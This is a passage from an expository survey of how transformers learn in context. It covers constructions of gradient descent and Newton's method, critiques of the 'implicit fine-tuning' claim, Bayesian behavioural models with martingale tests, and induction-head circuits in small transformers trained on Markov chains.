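The construction differs from a language model in two ways. First, it has no softmax. A softmax head whose values are the outputs 2 and 4 can only produce an average between 2 and 4, so it needs a fixed multiplier afterwards to reach 6. Second, each position holds both an input and its output, whereas in "3→5" the two are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that an additional attention layer can merge them. When they trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step rather than two, and its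 first layer had become sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer was merging the tokens.

### What trained regression models turned out to do

A construction doesn't show whether training would find those weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on regression problems in 2022 and found that they performed about as well as least squares, the standard method for finding the coefficients with the smallest squared error. This established that trained transformers can do regression in context, but not how they do it.

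Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of new problems, each with ten examples and a randomly drawn rule. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights also matched those constructed by hand to perform that step, and a network with weights halfway between the two had the same error as either. The match in weights is stronger evidence than the match in predictions because it concerns the network's internals, not just its output. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this result. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that at the optimum such a layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step differently in different directions.

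The match weakens with depth. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a variant, GD++, in which each step also transforms the inputs to correct for the curvature of the error. For a five-layer network, they had to tune GD++ separately at each layer, which added ten parameters in total. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but mixing the trained weights with the hand-made ones now raised the error.

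*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can carry out four elementary operations (moving numbers between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing, and taking weighted sums) and builds two learning algorithms from them. The first is gradient descent, and the second solves ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, exactly by updating the solution one example at a time. For inputs with *d* numbers, the size of the transformer's vectors must grow in proportion to *d* for a gradient step and *d*² for the exact update.

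They noted that trained models "might implement other learning algorithms", and they designed a test that could tell some of these apart. With eight-number inputs and fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly, so valid algorithms can make different predictions for a new input. On data without noise, a trained 16-layer transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares, which picks the smallest coefficients that fit. They were much further from those of one gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, and nearest-neighbour methods. The best-fitting algorithm changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise, and the largest models behaved like ideal Bayesian predictors.

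By the end of 2022, the same kind of training appeared to produce gradient descent in one small network and something close to exact least squares in a larger one.

### First-order or second-order methods

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that larger regression models do not run gradient descent. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses the curvature to determine how far to move in each direction.

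Their candidate is iterative Newton's method. Least squares requires the inverse of a matrix *S* built from the inputs, and Newton's method improves a guess *M* at that inverse by repeating

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

In the doubling example, *S* is just 1² + 2² = 5, so the correct inverse is 0.2. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the method moves to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying each guess by 10 (the sum of outputs times inputs) gives the coefficient, and multiplying again by 3 gives the prediction. Here it is beside gradient descent with η = 0.2:

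| Prediction for 3 | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |

The two methods agree at first and both end at 6, but gradient descent halves its error at every step, while Newton's method roughly squares its own.

The gap between gradient descent and Newton's method widens when the error is much more sensitive to some coefficients than to others, as in the prompt "3→5, 10→12, 7→". The line through these pairs has a slope of 1 and a constant of 2. Because the inputs are as large as 10, a small error in the slope changes the predictions far more than the same error in the constant. A learning rate small enough for the steepest direction is far too small for the flattest, where gradient descent needs about 1,150 steps to remove 99% of the error. Newton's method needs fewer than 20. A single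 gradient step can be tuned to give the correct answer, 9, but its slope is 1.26 and its constant is 0.16, so for a query of 20 it would answer 25.4 instead of 22.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on regression problems and read off a prediction after every layer. The predictions improved at about the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching about three iterations. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some single layers. The transformers also performed well on data whose curvature differed greatly between directions, where gradient descent performs poorly. Fu and colleagues supported these results by constructing a transformer in which each additional layer performs one Newton iteration. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended such constructions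 to logistic regression, which predicts a category rather than a number.

This is good evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence against gradient descent more broadly, since GD++ already corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues report that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and converges at second-order rates. They take this as support for their view, but it could equally support the other side. The two groups largely agree that trained regression models correct for curvature, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call an algorithm that does so.

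### Why matching outputs do not identify the algorithm

In the doubling example, one well-chosen gradient step, least squares and Newton's method all give 6, just as averaging and the nearest-example method both give 9 for the number prompt. Researchers can tell algorithms apart by using harder problems, as Akyürek and colleagues did with too few examples to determine the answer, or by following the prediction through the layers, as Fu and colleagues did. But a middle layer does not output a prediction, so Fu and colleagues trained a separate readout for each layer. Like any probe, such a readout cannot show that the network uses the prediction, and readouts from two networks that take different intermediate steps might give equally good predictions.

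Some algorithms compute the same function, so no set of prompts could tell them apart by their outputs, even in principle. In the two routes to 6, for example, the model either learns a coefficient and applies it, or compares the query with stored examples and adds up their outputs. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, prove a broader equivalence. With squared error, fixed features and a linear final step, adapting a model's parameters to the context and routing the input according to the context both amount to kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the examples. Such procedures differ only in their intermediate steps, which is why causal abstraction requires tests with swapped activations as well as matching answers.

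A model may also have no single algorithm to identify. Bai and colleagues (2023) proved that one transformer can contain several statistical methods and select a suitable one for each prompt. According to the summary in *When Context Sticks* (2026), their constructions include least squares, regularized regression and several steps of gradient descent on a broad class of smooth error functions. A fixed set of weights could therefore fit the pairs exactly when they look clean and shrink the coefficients when they look noisy. If a model worked this way, a researcher who tested it only on clean pairs would correctly report least squares but still mispredict its answer to "3→5, 10→16, 7→". The learning procedure would consist of the selection rule and all the methods it selects from, so its description would be longer than that of any one method.

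### Do pretrained language models run gradient descent?

All the trained networks discussed so far were trained only on regression problems. In 2023, Dai and colleagues studied GPT-style models trained on ordinary text. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which uses the examples to change the model's weights. Because the two altered the models' activations in similar ways, Dai and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

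In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a control that the original lacked, a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows can't come from learning. On how attention outputs change, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one (on one sentiment dataset, 0.09 for the untrained model and 0.05 for the trained one, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They also showed that one of the original measures could give 0.25 for two random changes. On a corrected comparison of attention patterns, the trained model did score higher on several datasets, so some weak evidence remained.

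Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch between fine-tuning and in-context learning. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on the error at the output, and therefore on all the layers above it, whereas a layer in a model reading a prompt receives information only from the layers below. They devised a version of gradient descent that respects this restriction. Across six datasets, it raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

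Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the constructions prove only that a transformer can implement gradient descent with some choice of weights. They don't prove that training on text produces weights that learn in context this way. Anwar and colleagues also found this gap in the case for learned optimization.

Shen and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence, of uneven strength, against the second statement. They first noted that in von Oswald's construction more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, while the real matrices are far less sparse. I do not find this persuasive, because the construction fixes only the products of certain matrices. One can multiply the key matrix by almost any matrix, undo that in the query matrix, and get the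 same computation from matrices that look dense.

Shen and colleagues' argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result regardless of their order, but in-context learning does not. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied far more than when the model was fine-tuned on those examples, even with versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, but in-context learning could still be a rough form of gradient descent that gives some positions more weight than others.

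Finally, they directly compared the outputs of LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on the examples in the prompt and after reading them in context. The two methods produced different accuracies and different rankings of likely next words. Fine-tuning did poorly with little data, reaching 42% accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69% with 512. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, until the model had converged, whereas the constructions describe a few steps on a small internal model. They also tried updating only one matrix in one layer to imitate such an internal model, but acknowledged that they could not search all the other places it might be. Their experiments are strong evidence against Dai's claim but only weak evidence against a gradient-like procedure somewhere in the network.

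A newer test has made the claim less clear rather than reviving it. *The Alchemy of Thought*, a paper from January 2026, compared in-context learning with ordinary classifiers trained on the same examples. It reports that in-context learning behaves similarly both to classifiers trained by gradient descent and to nearest-neighbour classifiers. Those procedures are very different, so if a model's behaviour resembles both, neither resemblance provides much evidence about the mechanism.

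### Rewriting a prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues prove, without relying on regression or linear attention, that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to the block's MLP weights. A reader could easily take this as proof that in-context learning is a kind of training.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let *a* be the attention output at the query when the examples are absent, and *a′* the output when they are present. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. We want a change Δ*W* that makes the MLP treat *a* as it would have treated *a′*:

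$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$$

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves the requirement that Δ*W* times *a* equal *W*(*a′* − *a*). The following matrix meets it, because multiplying it by *a* produces the squared length of *a* on top, which cancels the denominator:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. Many other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one makes the smallest total change to *W*.

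Suppose *W* is the single row (1, 1), *a* = (1, 2), and the examples shift *a* to *a′* = (3, 2). With the examples, the MLP computes 3 + 2 = 5. Without them it would compute 1 + 2 = 3, so Δ*W* must add 2 to the output. The formula gives Δ*W* = 2 × (1, 2)/5 = (0.4, 0.8). Applying the altered row (1.4, 1.8) to the original *a* = (1, 2) gives 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, the same output as with the examples.

In a real transformer block, the attention output both feeds the MLP and bypasses it through the residual stream, so an exact match also requires changing a bias vector. With both changes at every layer, the equivalence holds for a stack of blocks. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, where the outputs with the prompt and with the altered weights agreed to about one part in a million.

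The proof holds regardless of what *W* contains or how the attention layer works, provided that *a* is not zero. Dherin and colleagues point out that the identity therefore holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. It holds just as exactly for a transformer with random weights that answers the number prompt with gibberish as for one that answers 9, so it can't explain the difference between them. It would fail the control that Deutch and colleagues applied to Dai's measurements.

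The formula also cannot predict anything by itself, because calculating Δ*W* requires *a′*, which comes from running the attention layer on the full prompt. It therefore does not explain how attention gets from "3→5, 10→12" to a useful shift in the activations, which is what we wanted to understand.

The same caution applies to Dherin and colleagues' result that each additional token changes the implicit weights by a step of gradient descent. The error function is different for every token and is defined by the step it is meant to explain. Any sequence can be described this way. For example, the numbers 5, 3, 8 are gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the function 2*w* and then on −5*w*. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the form follows from algebra and that the content lies in the particular updates.

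We can learn something from those updates because their properties vary between networks. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning on the same examples. They also shrank steadily with more examples, whereas in a recurrent network, which reads the prompt through a running memory instead of attention, their size never settled. Neither finding follows from the identity, so the results could have been different.

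Another open question is whether one change works for many queries. The exact Δ*W* depends on the query, so the change that reproduces the prompt's effect on 7 may not do so for 20. A learned rule such as "add 2" should apply to both. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single fixed change that approximates the exact ones over a set of queries. In a small one-layer transformer trained on regression, a change fitted to as many as 100 queries also worked well on new ones. This result comes closer to finding a learned rule than the exact identity does, because the fixed change could have failed on new queries. The same test would be worth trying on Llama-3 with the number prompt.

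### From possible algorithms to actual ones

The constructions show that a transformer can learn from its prompt and still be intelligible. Von Oswald's hand-made layer learns in context, and one line of algebra describes its operation. A trained single layer matched it, so training can also arrive at such a solution, at least when the network is tiny and the task is linear regression.

These constructions show that a transformer could run certain learning algorithms, but they give much less reason to expect that a particular language model uses any of them. Transformers can implement gradient descent, ridge regression, Newton's method, logistic regression and procedures that choose among several methods, so finding that a transformer learns in context is not strong evidence for any one of these. Researchers have also proved that prompts can make a fixed transformer approximate almost any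 function. Each new proof adds a candidate without eliminating the others. Finding out which algorithm, if any of these, Llama-3 uses to complete "3→5, 10→12, 7→" with 9 requires examining Llama-3 itself.

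## Models that predict in-context learning from behaviour alone

Some researchers try to predict a model's answers without examining its internal computation. They treat the model as a reasoner that weighs the evidence in its prompt, and test whether a formula with a few adjustable parameters predicts its answers. Where such a formula works, it gives a short description of the behaviour it covers, even if nobody knows how the network produces that behaviour.

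### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

According to Zhou and colleagues, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to explain in-context learning this way. It starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the same ability leads the model to predict "Polish".

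On this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks the prompt might belong to, with each task weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})\; p(\text{task})$$

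The last factor, the prior, reflects how common the task was in training. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable the prompt would be if it came from that task. In "3→5, 10→12, 7→", adding 2 and the quadratic from the first section both fit the two pairs perfectly. If the prompt is equally likely under both, the model answers 9 because adding 2 has the higher prior.

For example, suppose a model was trained on only two kinds of list. In the first kind, which made up 90% of its training, the first number of each pair is any whole number from 1 to 20, and the second is 2 more. In the other kind, the first number is one of the eight primes below 20, and the second is the next prime. The pair 3→5 fits both rules, but a pair starts with 3 one time in 20 in the first kind of list and one time in 8 in the second. The pair therefore multiplies the odds that the list is of primes by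 2.5. So does every other pair that fits both rules, and so does the query, because 7 is also prime.

| Prompt | Odds of primes against "add 2" | Probability of 11 | Probability of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7→ | 0.28 | 22% | 78% |
| 3→5, 7→ | 0.69 | 41% | 59% |
| 3→5, 5→7, 7→ | 1.74 | 63% | 37% |
| 3→5, 5→7, 11→13, 7→ | 4.34 | 81% | 19% |

After two demonstrations, the preferred answer switches from 9 to 11, although every pair so far fits "add 2". A single 10→12 pair anywhere in the list would permanently switch the answer back to 9, because 10 is not prime.

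Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference works when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between unseen states. Prompts make the inference harder because they don't read like training documents. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof shows that predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the task than the unusual format obscures. It also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks that generated the training text.

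Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed a similar mixture of tasks in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one. That seems right for adding 2, but much less obviously right for translating into Kalamang, a language new to the model.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. But larger networks learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones. A theory that considers only the training distribution cannot explain this difference.

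### Forecasting what training will produce

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how networks behave at every stage of training, including early on, when the fit is still poor. They trained transformers on three problems. In the simplest, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Each network trained on a fixed number of urns, *D*, with different mixes of ball types.

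They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor estimates which of the *D* training urns the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor allows for any urn, so it relies on counts of the balls drawn so far. With eight types of ball, if 4 of the first 10 are red, it puts the chance that the next is red at (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 28%. Gibson and colleagues saw much the same division between memorizing and generalizing in their networks.

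Wurgaft and colleagues predict that a network's output will be a blend of the two, with weight *w* on memorizing and 1 − *w* on generalizing:

$$\log \frac{w}{1-w} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data. *K_M* and *K_G* are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. A table of a thousand urns takes more space than a counting rule, so early in training the second term favours generalizing. As *N* grows, the first term increasingly offsets the second, and the network gradually shifts towards memorizing.

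They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs, using some of the training conditions from 11 runs, and the formula also predicted the outputs under the other conditions. They repeated this with different network widths, prompt lengths and problem sizes. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. The rank correlation for the urns was 0.97, and the agreement for the third problem, a classification task, was 0.92.

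The formula also predicted, though nobody had built this into it, that the time before a network switches from generalizing to memorizing would grow faster than in proportion to *D*. This happened, although the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

This is about as good as behavioural forecasting gets, but it depended on knowing exactly which tasks the networks had trained on. That knowledge let Wurgaft and colleagues write down both predictors in advance, which nobody can do for Llama-3. They also chose problems where two predictors account for nearly all of the networks' behaviour, and modelled only sequences from the training tasks.

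*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) extended the theory to heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme cases are relatively common. It found that heavy tails help a model select the right task when the prompt differs from its training data, but make it generalize worse, especially when data are scarce.

### Learning curves in language models

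With a pretrained language model, researchers have to estimate the priors and likelihoods from its answers. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' rule to derive how the probability of a correct answer should rise with the number of examples, *n*. In the simplest version, the right task has prior ρ and gives each example probability *P*, while all other tasks together give it probability *Q*:

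$$p_n = \frac{\rho P^{\,n+1} + (1-\rho)\, Q^{\,n+1}}{\rho P^{\,n} + (1-\rho)\, Q^{\,n}}$$

With ρ = 0.1, *P* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0.3, the probability rises from 0.36 to 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84 over the first four examples. The curve is steepest in the middle, where the evidence begins to outweigh the prior. For real models, Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by an efficiency coefficient, because some examples are more informative than others.

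Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. In one test, on small networks trained on synthetic text, they fitted each law to the first 5% of a learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law's typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, against 6.2% for the best of the other three. This advantage disappeared when they fitted the laws to whole curves. In seven language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law came second to an ordinary logistic curve. They therefore claim only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

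Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set a harder test by varying two things at once. Besides changing the number of examples, they used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after as many as 128 examples answered in the character of, for instance, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Their formula for the probability *p* of an answer in character is

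$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *b* is the model's initial inclination, *m* the strength of the steering and *N* the number of examples. On their interpretation, examples add evidence while steering changes the prior. With invented values of *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model becomes more likely than not to answer in character after 16 examples, because the square root of 16 is 4. Steering that contributes 2 to the sum would lower the threshold to four examples.

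The formula has only four fitted numbers, yet its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. It also predicted where the model would switch from one pattern of answers to the other.

However, it worked only within a limited range of steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than it fits the raw data.

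The exponent is a further problem for the Bayesian interpretation. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule makes 16 of them count 16 times as much as one, but in the invented case they count only four times as much. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount because earlier work had found that models' predictions improve in this slower way. They have established a law that resembles Bayesian updating with a correction that still needs an explanation.

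### A property that Bayesian predictions must have

When several curves fit equally well, a good fit cannot show that a model is Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for a requirement that holds for any prior. If the order of the data is irrelevant, as with coin flips, a Bayesian learner's prediction should stay the same on average when it adds data generated from its own predictions, because those data contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

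Take a coin that has landed heads twice and tails once, and a learner that started out regarding every possible bias as equally likely. It gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads. Now let it invent one flip first and count it as real. If the invented flip is heads, its estimate rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, the estimate falls to 3/6. It invents heads 60% of the time, so the average is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

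Falck and colleagues gave language models real data of this kind, had them generate continuations, and checked whether their predictions drifted more than chance would allow in a Bayesian model. The models included Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated another 25, though GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. In one test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases, both failed.

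The longer runs are weaker evidence against the Bayesian hypothesis than they seem, because small errors accumulate. A model that departs from Bayesian prediction on 1% of its steps will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, and kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers because of it. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coins. They still conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false for the models they tested.

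In reply to the wider debate, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They are mainly answering the objection that a network that generalizes cannot be Bayesian, because memorizing would predict its training data better. Their answer is good, because a learner that also prefers simple solutions can be optimal and still generalize. But it does not address the martingale test, which applies to every prior.

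A defender could instead deny that the models treat order as irrelevant. Order usually matters in ordinary text, and a reader who suspects a trend in a list of flips can be rational. Xie and colleagues' theory already allows for this, because each example in their hidden Markov models depends on the previous ones. Their trained networks were also sensitive to the order of examples, as language models are.

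This defence could be used to explain away any result. A language model's next-token probabilities define a probability for every possible text, so its answers are trivially the correct Bayesian updates of that distribution. The hypothesis is testable only if someone specifies the tasks and the assumptions about order before looking at the answers. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for their small networks, and Falck and colleagues did it for language models, where the predictions failed.

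The formulas for learning curves also leave out the form of the prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can characterize it fully. According to a published summary, the experiments covered four models and nine families of formal-language tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions from each model. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples and the models' results converged, as one would expect if evidence gradually outweighs different priors. But the gains also depended on the style of the prompt and were steepest for a plain list of examples, so Arora's and Bigelow's formulas would each need new fitted values whenever someone rewrote the prompt.

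### What a short formula can establish

For the urn networks, two predictors and three fitted numbers reproduce nearly all of the behaviour Wurgaft and colleagues measured. This is strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning never has a short description. For Llama-3.1, the short formula predicts only how the probability of one answer changes with the number of examples and the strength of steering, for a persona the researchers have already chosen.

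To predict Llama's answer to "3→5, 10→12, 7→", we would need to know every task it considers, the prior probability of each, and the probability of the prompt under each. Bayes' rule is one line long, but these inputs depend on the model's knowledge of the world. The behavioural evidence makes it more plausible that the learning procedure includes a compact updating rule, but it does not show whether the knowledge that rule uses can be compressed.

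A correct forecast also doesn't identify the mechanism. Xie and colleagues found that both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned in context on their synthetic text, though standard LSTMs have no attention heads. Their theory applies equally to both because it concerns the training text, not the network. In Marr's terms, it is a computational-level theory.

In linear regression, for example, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, and a transformer could compute it by either of the methods that Akyürek and colleagues constructed. The weight *w* in Wurgaft's formula also need not correspond to anything in the network. A network might blend the outputs of separate memorizing and generalizing parts, or it might produce intermediate answers through a single computation.

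Bigelow and colleagues don't identify the algorithm, but they ask whether it resembles known methods of approximate inference, such as averaging over random samples. Steering usually changed the model's answers only when they applied it at one layer or a few neighbouring ones, so the quantity their formula treats as belief may be concentrated in those layers.

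## Small transformers trained from scratch and taken apart

Researchers can most easily work out how a network computes its answers when the network is small and they trained it themselves. They choose the rule that generates the data, so they know the best possible answer to every prompt, and the network has few enough parts that they can test every connection. Several groups have done this with two-layer transformers that read sequences of meaningless symbols instead of text.

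### Learning a table of probabilities from the prompt

The sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table lists these probabilities, for example that B follows A 60% of the time. The network is not given the table, so to predict well it has to estimate the relevant probabilities from the sequence in its prompt.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on this task and drew a new table at random for every sequence, which made memorizing tables useless. Most of their chains had two or three symbols. With three, a prompt might look like this:

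> A B C A B A C A B A

The current symbol is A, so the best method uses only the symbols that followed the earlier As, which were B three times and C once. It adds 1 to each count to allow for successors that haven't appeared yet. This gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 57%, C 29% and A 14%. A cruder method ignores the current symbol and counts how often each symbol occurs. There are five As, three Bs and two Cs, so with the same allowance A is the most likely next symbol, at (5 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 46%.

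The networks learned these methods in order of complexity. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, then they counted single symbols, and then they switched rapidly to counting pairs. By the end of training, they performed nearly as well as possible.

### How two attention heads count pairs

An ordinary induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed. Edelman and colleagues call theirs a statistical induction head because it averages over all the earlier occurrences to get the frequency of each token that followed. It needs two attention heads, one in each layer.

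The head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies its symbol. Afterwards, each position holds two symbols:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | C | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Symbol before it | – | A | B | C | A | B | A | C | A | B |

The head in the second layer then compares the current symbol, A, with the bottom row. It finds matches at positions 2, 5, 7 and 9 and gives each a quarter of its attention. It copies the middle-row symbols at these positions, B, B, C and B. Their average is three quarters B and one quarter C, the raw frequencies of what followed A.

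This only works exactly if the second head ignores every position that doesn't match. In a real network, a match receives some finite multiple of the attention that other positions receive. If that multiple is *e*^β, the head's output for this prompt depends on β as follows:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 48% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 74% | 25% |

At β = 0 the head attends to all ten positions equally and returns the frequencies of single symbols. As β grows, its output moves smoothly to the frequencies of pairs. The cruder method, counting single symbols, is therefore a special case of counting pairs, and a half-trained head gives an answer between the two.

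Edelman and colleagues chose weights by hand to prove that two attention layers can do this, much as von Oswald and colleagues did for gradient descent. They also found the same attention pattern in the heads of their trained networks. An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but interventions are needed to establish whether the rest of the network relies on what the head copies.

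### Counting or recognizing

Gibson and colleagues (*Physical Review X*, November 2026) carried out such interventions and also gave their networks an alternative to counting. They generated every training sequence from one of a fixed set of *K* random tables over ten symbols. In their main experiments, *K* ranged from 8 to 1,024, and sequences had up to 256 symbols. The networks had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. The dimensions they give imply about 91,000 weights.

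Because the tables never change, a network can store them in its weights, use the prompt to recognize which table is in play, and look up the next symbol's probabilities. As in Xie and colleagues' theory, its prediction is then a weighted average, here over the stored tables. The network can calculate *w_k*, the weight of table *k*, from how often each symbol occurs or, more reliably, from which symbol follows which:

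$$w_k \propto \prod_i P_k(s_i) \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_k \propto \prod_i T_k(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$$

Here *s_i* is the symbol at position *i*, *P_k* is the frequency of each symbol in long sequences from table *k*, and *T_k* is the probability in that table that one symbol follows another.

That makes four strategies, since a network can count or recognize, using either single symbols or pairs. Each can give a different answer to the same prompt. Suppose there are two symbols and two stored tables. The sequence switches symbols 90% of the time under one table and 10% of the time under the other. The prompt is "A B A B A".

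| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Counting symbols | Two of the five symbols are B, so (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 43% |
| Counting pairs | B followed both earlier As, so (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) | 75% |
| Recognizing from symbols | Both tables produce As and Bs equally often, so either is equally likely | 50% |
| Recognizing from pairs | Four switches in a row favour the switching table by 6,561 to 1 | 90% |

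Recognizing the table from pairs is the best strategy for sequences from the training tables, and it needs much less data than counting. With 128 tables, it came close to its final accuracy after about 100 symbols, whereas counting pairs needed about 10,000 to match it. But it fails on sequences from a new table, because it can only choose among stored tables.

Park, Lubana and colleagues had already reported in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) that transformers move between these strategies during training. Gibson and colleagues reproduced this result. They compared their networks' predictions with those of the four ideal predictors, on sequences from both old and new tables, and nearly always found a close match with one of the four. All the networks began by counting symbols. Those trained on few tables then learned to recognize those tables,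 first from symbols and gradually from pairs, while those trained on many switched abruptly to counting pairs. Networks trained on an intermediate number counted pairs for a while and later drifted towards recognizing tables.

When *K* is large, comparing outputs doesn't show whether a network is counting symbols or recognizing from symbols, because both give nearly equal probabilities to all ten symbols. Gibson and colleagues therefore measured the attention patterns too. In networks that counted pairs, the second head concentrated on positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, whereas in networks that recognized tables, it spread its attention over the whole sequence.

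### Tracing the circuits one connection at a time

Because blocks only add to the residual stream, a researcher can change what one earlier source contributes to a later block's input without changing the other contributions. Gibson and colleagues treated each connection between a source and a later block as an edge in a graph. After they split the attention heads into their query, key and value computations, the graph had 23 edges.

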